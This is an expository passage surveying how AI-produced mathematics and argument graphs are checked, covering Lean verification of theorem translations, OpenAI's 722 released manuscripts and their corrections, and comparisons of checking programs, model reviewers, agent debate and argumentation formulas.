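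Chen and colleagues tested translation on the statements of 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. They used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge whether each translation kept the original meaning.

| Model running Turing Agent | Lean accepts the translation | Accepted and keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 62% |

About 40% of the translations that Lean accepted therefore failed the review of meaning. Turing Agent is supposed to return a translation only after its own review approves it, so the two reviews must often have disagreed. The test doesn't show which was right, because Chen and colleagues don't report how often GPT-6.1 Sol makes mistakes. With the same models, Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached only 41% and 29%.

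The task was much easier when the formal statement was already given. On 248 such theorems, Turing Agent completed more than 82% of the proofs with either model. Claude Code did slightly better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completing 87%, so Turing Agent's main advantage is in translating statements.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test of these checks so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced a collection of new results from an unreleased model. The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, selected from the model's work on about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%.

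About 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with a complete Lean proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the others might contain errors. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures differ somewhat and may measure different things.

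Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that even for the results with Lean proofs, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but that the group did not endorse the findings.

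OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. It withdrew one because a sign error invalidated an argument in it, and the other two because they depended on a construction from the first. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend, who was not surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Lean would not accept a proof with such an error, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete Lean proof.

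The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some changes repaired proofs, while others corrected theorem statements or clarified their assumptions. It is unclear whose checks exposed the sign error. Fakti reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The difference matters because an internal audit could examine every manuscript, while outside experts will read mostly the ones that interest them.

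That reading is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that seven were relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects those without Lean proofs to include errors, some possibly serious. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* counts 719 manuscripts after the withdrawals. An Infobae article dated 29 November still puts the share of main results with Lean proofs at about 42%.

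Other researchers have begun to complete the missing Lean proofs. Chen and colleagues found that 22 of the collection's 121 problems in theoretical computer science had no complete Lean proof, a much smaller share than in the collection as a whole. If their count is comparable with the one for the whole collection, fewer than a quarter of the results in other fields have a complete Lean proof. Turing Agent completed three of the 22, with help from Lean code that OpenAI had already written.

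The hardest of the three problems concerns a random process that adds conditions to a logical formula until no assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies them all. The manuscript claims that the variance of the stopping time grows at most in proportion to the number of variables, $n$. OpenAI's Lean code had proved only a weaker bound, proportional to $n \log n$. Turing Agent verified 108 intermediate claims before Lean accepted the stronger bound. It verified 27 for another problem, about properties of random networks.

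The third manuscript, "Uniform matrix hitting points in every positive characteristic", constructs matrices that detect whether certain formulas are always zero in number systems of positive characteristic, such as arithmetic modulo a prime. Turing Agent instead proved a companion result for number systems of characteristic zero, such as the rational numbers. OpenAI's existing code already contained the central argument, so the remaining work was mainly to connect it to the formal statement. Lean and the final review both accepted the proof, and Chen and colleagues say clearly that the target was the companion result. But someone who saw only the title and the Lean certificate could easily conclude that Lean had checked the result for positive characteristic.

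## Argument graphs checked by code and by a model

Few authors could translate an empirical argument into Lean, since most of its steps are defeasible. An argument graph formalizes only the argument's structure and leaves the claims in ordinary English. A program can check the structure exactly, but a person or a model still has to judge whether each link is good.

### Building a graph with a creator and a reviewer

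In *CAF-Gen*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) describe a system that builds detailed argument graphs of student essays. It starts with 402 essays in which people had already marked the claims, the premises and the links of support and attack, and adds the details required by Carneades, a formal model of argument. In Carneades, each argument has premises, a conclusion, a direction (for or against) and a scheme, which is a standard pattern such as "argument from expert opinion". Some statements are exceptions, which block an argument if they hold. Each statement has a proof standard, which sets how much evidence it needs.

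A creator agent writes the graph. A reviewer agent, which runs on the same model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), then checks whether identifiers are unique, whether the labels suit the text, and whether anything from the original graph has disappeared. If it reports errors or warnings, the graph goes back to the creator, for up to five rounds. In one case, the creator had labelled one argument as an argument from positive consequences. The reviewer pointed to the essay's remark that people who ignore trends "would have a hard time" and suggested negative consequences instead, and the creator changed the label.

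The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the graphs on the first attempt and 91.3% within five rounds. This shows that the creator could satisfy the reviewer, but not necessarily that the graphs improved. Bąba and Chudziak also compared the first and final versions for ten corrected essays and preferred the final one every time. This is more direct evidence of improvement, but the sample was small and they were judging their own system. They found some of the reviewer's objections debatable or too strict.

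For every 100 links that people had marked, the accepted graphs kept about 99 and added about 49 (99.1% recall, 67.1% precision). Some additions were sensible. In an essay on student housing, the system connected an isolated claim, that dormitories and apartments both have benefits, to the passages describing those benefits. Bąba and Chudziak examined ten essays in detail and approved of the changes in eight. Nobody checked the added links in essays outside this sample, so it is unclear how many of those links represent support that the essays don't contain.

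### Debating only the doubtful links

In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), the same two researchers use debate to decide whether a link exists. A manager agent reads two marked passages from one paragraph and estimates the probabilities that the first supports, attacks, or has no relation to the second. If its confidence in the top label exceeds 0.70, the system accepts that label. Otherwise, two agents defend the two most probable labels for two rounds, and a judge reads the transcript. The judge must answer "no relation" if neither side bases its case on the text.

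Of 2,407 pairs of passages, 332 went to debate, which corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong. When the system debated every pair, it corrected 249 labels and made 236 wrong. If the second count includes the same 332 debates, debating the other 2,075 pairs, which the manager was confident about, corrected 165 labels and made 188 wrong. The manager was presumably right about most of these pairs, so debate had more correct labels to change than wrong ones to fix. The same is true when a model that is usually right revises its own answers.

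The benefit of selective debate is less certain than it appears from these counts. Averaged over the three labels, the F1 score was 0.585 with selective debate, 0.561 with debate on everything and 0.578 for a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bąba and Chudziak did not test the small lead for statistical significance, and they chose the threshold using results on the same test pairs. The judge ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the manager on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, so passing the doubtful pairs to the stronger model without a debate might have worked as well. The experiment didn't include that comparison.

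Every method was bad at recognising attacks. The best F1 score for that label was 0.427, but this figure is imprecise because only 42 of the test pairs were attacks. A single mistake about an attack can reverse the conclusions that a program draws from the graph.

### Which arguments survive an attack

The usual rules for drawing those conclusions come from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, ignoring what the arguments say. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The most cautious of Dung's rules, called grounded semantics, accepts every argument that has no attackers, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats the second step until there is nothing left to add.

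Suppose A attacks B, and B attacks C. The set of accepted arguments grows as follows:

$$\varnothing \;\rightarrow\; \{A\} \;\rightarrow\; \{A, C\}.$$

Argument A has no attackers, so it stands. A attacks B, which is C's only attacker, so C stands too. If we remove A's attack on B, A and B both stand, and C falls because nothing defends it against B.

In the damaged arithmetic paper, C could be the argument that sorting helps on longer problems because the sorted model scored higher. B is the objection that this model trained for an extra 10,000 steps, which could explain the gap. A is the authors' reply that the 20,000 in the methods section is a typing error and that the logs record 10,000. With these attacks, C stands. If the authors withdraw the reply, C falls. The argument for the paper's finding uses C as a premise, so B also attacks that argument, which falls with C. A solver, a program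 that applies Dung's rule, gives the same result every time and always updates the finding, which an agent revising a draft can fail to do.

But the solver takes the attacks as given. Suppose the authors reply instead that many published studies train their models for unequal lengths, which doesn't answer the objection. If a model still records this reply as an attack on B, the solver will restore C as before.

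A missing argument can distort the result as much as a bad one. A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper, with the same main title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives a medical example. Guidelines favour one drug and a recent trial favours another, so the arguments for the two drugs attack each other. Some experts think the trial had too little evidence, and their argument attacks the one for the second drug. Other experts think the evidence was sufficient, and the two groups' arguments attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so grounded semantics accepts none of them. If the graph left out the argument defending the trial, nothing would attack the argument against it. The solver would then reject the argument for the second drug and accept the one for the guidelines' drug, even though the experts still disagree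 about the trial.

### A planted fault in each of 404 graphs

Bąba and Chudziak compared a model reviewer with a checking program in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (October 2026). They used 112 short texts for which people had drawn complete argument graphs, and a program converted these graphs into a Carneades-style format. They made 404 copies with one fault each. The fault was a missing required field, two items with the same identifier, a reference to an item that didn't exist, or circular support, where a claim ends up supporting itself through a chain of other claims.

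The reviewer was Gemini 3.7 Flash with a role description based on the reviewer in CAF-Gen. It examined every graph, faulty or not, three times, for a total of 1,548 calls.

| Planted fault | Copies | Model caught it at least once | Model caught it all three times | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reference to a missing item | 112 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
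| Circular support | 70 | 97% | 97% | 100% |

The program scored perfectly because each fault breaks a rule it is designed to check. The model did nearly as well, even on circular support, where it had to follow several links. However, of the 112 correct graphs, it objected to 11 (9.8%) and gave different verdicts across three identical calls on 6.2%. The program objected to none of these graphs and always gives the same verdict on the same graph. It took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took nearly three seconds.

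Some of the false alarms occurred because the reviewer misread exceptions, treating a premise that blocks an argument as support for it, although the prompt explained the convention. The reviewer objected to eight of the 58 correct graphs with exceptions (13.8%) and three of the 54 without them (5.6%), but this difference could be due to chance.

The count of false alarms excludes most of the reviewing model's objections. Of its 261 objections to the correct graphs, 218 concerned the argument schemes. The original annotations had no schemes, so the conversion program had added the scheme labels mechanically. Bąba and Chudziak agreed with most of these 218 objections, although the checking program had accepted the same labels. The model was therefore useful for judging whether a label suits the text, which the checking program can't do.

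The graphs had only three to ten nodes, which Bąba and Chudziak think may be why the reviewer found cycles so easily. They tested only one model. The faults were in the graph's form, and only one of them, circular support, is also a fault in reasoning. The graph of the damaged arithmetic paper would have complete fields, valid references and no cycles, so the checking program would pass it. Dycke and Gurevych's null result for paper reviewers suggests that a model that catches 97% of cycles may still miss a conclusion that doesn't follow from its evidence.

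### How many of the objections would be right

Half of a set of test graphs may be faulty, or more, but a working system might produce far fewer faults. Let $p$ be the share of graphs that are faulty, $d$ the share of faulty graphs that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of correct graphs that it objects to. The share of its objections that are right is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of graphs are faulty. If the reviewer detects 97% of faulty graphs and wrongly objects to 9.8% of correct ones, then in a set of 1,000 it would catch 48 or 49 of the 50 faulty graphs and object to about 93 of the 950 correct ones. About 34% of its objections would be right, so a creator that acted on all of them would change roughly two correct graphs for every faulty one it repaired.

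The share of objections that are right depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of graphs are faulty. If 20% were faulty, 71% of the objections would be right, and if 1% were, 9% would be. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on 11 graphs. Its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%, so if 5% of graphs were faulty, between 23% and 48% of the objections would be right.

Catching more faults would hardly help, because nearly all the wasted work comes from false alarms. Even if the reviewer caught every fault, only 35% of its objections would be right. Running the program first would remove these particular faults before the model saw the graphs. Any objection of this kind that the model then raised would be wrong, so there would be no reason to ask it to look for them.

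### A rule that nobody wrote down

The program can check only the rules it has been given. In another test, Bąba and Chudziak had Gemini 3.7 Flash add the Carneades details to the 112 graphs. For three kinds of label, including the proof standard, the format listed the permitted values, and the model never used any others. For the argument scheme, the format accepted any text, with only an informal request to use schemes from a standard catalogue. The model used labels from outside the catalogue for 27 arguments in 24 of the graphs. One was "argument_from_convergent_evidence", which describes how premises combine and isn't a scheme.

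According to Bąba and Chudziak, neither the program nor a model reviewer could detect these violations, because the program had no list to compare the labels with and the reviewer had no criterion to apply. With the list, the program could reject the invented labels, but it would still accept "argument from positive consequences" where the essay describes negative ones, because both schemes are on the list.

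### The proposed order of checks

Bąba and Chudziak propose using the cheapest sufficient check for each property of a graph, in this order:

1. A program checks the form of every graph, and that each statement appears in the source text. Any violation blocks the graph, and the creator gets its exact location.
2. A solver evaluates every graph that passes. If it can't evaluate a graph, the graph is blocked. If the main claim is defeated or undecided, the solver flags the graph but doesn't reject it.
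3. A model receives the graph and the solver's findings, and judges whether the graph matches the text.
4. Agents debate only the cases where the model is uncertain.
5. A person decides whatever the debate leaves unresolved.

A flag from the solver could mean that the graph misrepresents the text or that the text's argument fails. An accurate graph of a badly argued essay should show the main claim as defeated. In the arithmetic paper, for example, a flag on Conclusion 2 would be the right result.

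The order has a good rationale, but so far the experiments support only putting the program first. Bąba and Chudziak have not built the solver stage or run the stages together, so they don't know how the order would affect the number of revisions, the acceptance rate or the cost. They tested the program and the model on faults of form, which the model would no longer have to look for. They did not measure how well the model does its proposed job of judging whether schemes and links suit the text. The evidence for limiting debate comes from their earlier experiment, and the right threshold may differ between models.

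### Verdicts computed from a model's graph

Other systems use a solver to reach a verdict instead of to check a graph. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a model write one argument for a claim and one against it, and score each from 0 to 1. If the claim starts with a score of $v$, the supporting argument has a score of $s$ and the attacking argument a score of $a$, a fixed formula gives the claim's final score:

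$$v' = \begin{cases} v + (1-v)(s-a) & \text{if } s \geq a,\\ v - v(a-s) & \text{if } s < a.\end{cases}$$

The system labels a claim true if the result is above 0.5. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model scored the support at 0.85 and the attack at 0.70, and the result was 0.75, which implies a starting score of about 0.70. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the result would have been 0.575.

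The formula makes the verdict easy to contest. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attack that the model had scored at 0.9. A user who noticed the fallacy in the attack could reverse the verdict by lowering the attack's score to 0.5. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of a supporting argument can never lower the claim's score. A correction therefore can't move the verdict in the opposite direction from the one the user intended, as it might if a model rewrote its answer. But a mistaken correction can also change the verdict, since the formula doesn't check whether a change is justified.

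Models are less consistent when they weigh a debate without such a formula. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports that models' rankings of the arguments only partly match the formula's rankings and depend on the length of the debate and the order of the arguments.

Freedman and colleagues compared starting the claim at a neutral score with starting it at a score the model estimates. The table gives the accuracy with one supporting and one attacking argument.

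| Model and claims | Model asked directly | Graph, neutral start | Graph, model's own starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, questions needing several steps | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 74% | 83% |

The neutral version did worse than a direct question in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. With the model's own starting score, the graph did better than a direct question in eight combinations, worse in ten and the same in four. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's starting score for the claim, which the graph doesn't explain.

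The formula also has trouble with linked arguments. When a claim has several supporters with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, their combined support is

$$s = 1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_n).$$

Suppose the finding of the arithmetic paper starts at 0.5, and its two conclusions each score 0.9. Their combined support is 0.99, which raises the finding's score to 0.995. If the unequal training reduces Conclusion 2's score to zero, the finding still scores 0.95, although it can't be true unless both conclusions are. This happens because the formula treats the two conclusions as separate reasons. A Carneades graph can avoid this by listing them as premises of a single argument.

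The scores are another weakness. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports that models often give arguments a score of exactly 0 or 1, or score them 0.8 or higher regardless of quality. If one supporting argument has a score of 1, the combined support is 1 whatever the others score. *ARGORA* tries to reduce the problem by averaging separate scores for relevance, evidence and logical soundness.

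Combining graphs from several models has had mixed results. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, merge arguments that have similar meanings and the same role, and average their scores. The combined graph often forecast events better than one of the two models that supplied it, and sometimes better than both. Adding a second layer of arguments often made the forecasts worse. In one set of two-layer forecasts with a neutral start, Llama-3 and Mixtral scored 63% and 56% separately, but only 43% when combined. Gorur and colleagues suspect that the second layer contained irrelevant arguments. The formula gives such arguments weight if the model scores them highly.

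The newest comparison is less favourable to these systems. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested Freedman and colleagues' method on predicting outcomes, such as which side won, in six sets of debates and discussions. The method scored 65.7% with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two, while the same model answering directly scored 74.4%. Han and colleagues' own version bases its arguments on what each speaker said and takes the starting score from a separate model trained to choose among fixed answers. This version scored 78.4%, but the trained model scored 77.0% without any graph, and replacing the starting score it supplied with 0.5 lowered accuracy.

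Han and colleagues also use Dung's rule to filter contradictory evidence from the web. A model scores each source's credibility, and when two sources contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. Suppose three sources score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the second contradicts both of the others. The first defeats the second, so the first and third are accepted. If the model had given the first source 0.5, the second would have defeated both others, reversing the verdict on every source. Filtering improved fact-checking on two of the three datasets compared with using the credibility scores and accepted items as extra information, but on the third, letting the model see all the evidence worked better.
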